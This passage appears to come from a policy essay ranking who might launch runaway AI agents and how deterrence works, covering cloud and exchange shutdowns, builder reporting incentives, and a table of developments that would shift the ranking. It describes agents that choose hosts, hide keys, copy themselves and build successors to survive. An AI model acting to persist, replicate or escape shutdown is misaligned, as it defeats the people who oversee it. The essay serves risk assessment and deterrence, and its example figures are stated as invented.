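Cloud companies matter more than courts at this stage, because they can close accounts and check for copies on their own machines. Exchanges can freeze the agent's money. The builder may still be useful, since nobody else knows as much about how the agent chooses its hosts or where it keeps its keys. A government might therefore prevent more harm by promising lighter sentences to builders who report a runaway agent within hours than by only threatening longer ones, as long as the offer isn't so generous that it encourages launches.

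The order of events also affects how useful each kind of deterrence is. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on rivals sabotaging a project before it succeeds, so it is of little use once copies of the agent are running in several countries. A law that requires insurance before launch is also of little use by then. Both measures have to take effect while the agent still needs its builder.

### What would change the ranking

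Several of the positions in the table depend on facts that could change within a year.

| If this happened | The ranking would change like this |
|---|---|
| Developers stopped publishing open-weight models with strong hacking skills | Hobbyists would fall behind startups for defended networks, and criminals would depend on stolen keys |
| An agent could reliably earn more than it costs | Criminals would probably move to first place for survival, because a persistent agent could bring them a steady income |
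| Agents could improve themselves with a few dozen chips | Hobbyists, criminals and accelerationists could all try to build a successor, and numbers would start to matter more than money |
| Alert security teams stopped nearly all agents | States would increase their lead for defended networks, because they can combine agents with patient human experts |

The third change would matter most because it would remove the one obstacle that now keeps thousands of people from attempting the most dangerous level. The calculation for 10,000 hobbyists would then apply to successors as well as to break-ins.

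The ranking also depends on whether an assessor counts launches or harm. With the invented numbers above, 10,000 hobbyists would launch ten dangerous agents on average (10,000 × 0.1%) and five governments would launch one (5 × 20%). Governments are therefore the bigger concern only if one of their agents does more than ten times as much harm as a hobbyist's. That difference in harm is smaller if the agents can copy themselves, because the harm an agent does then depends less on its builder's budget.
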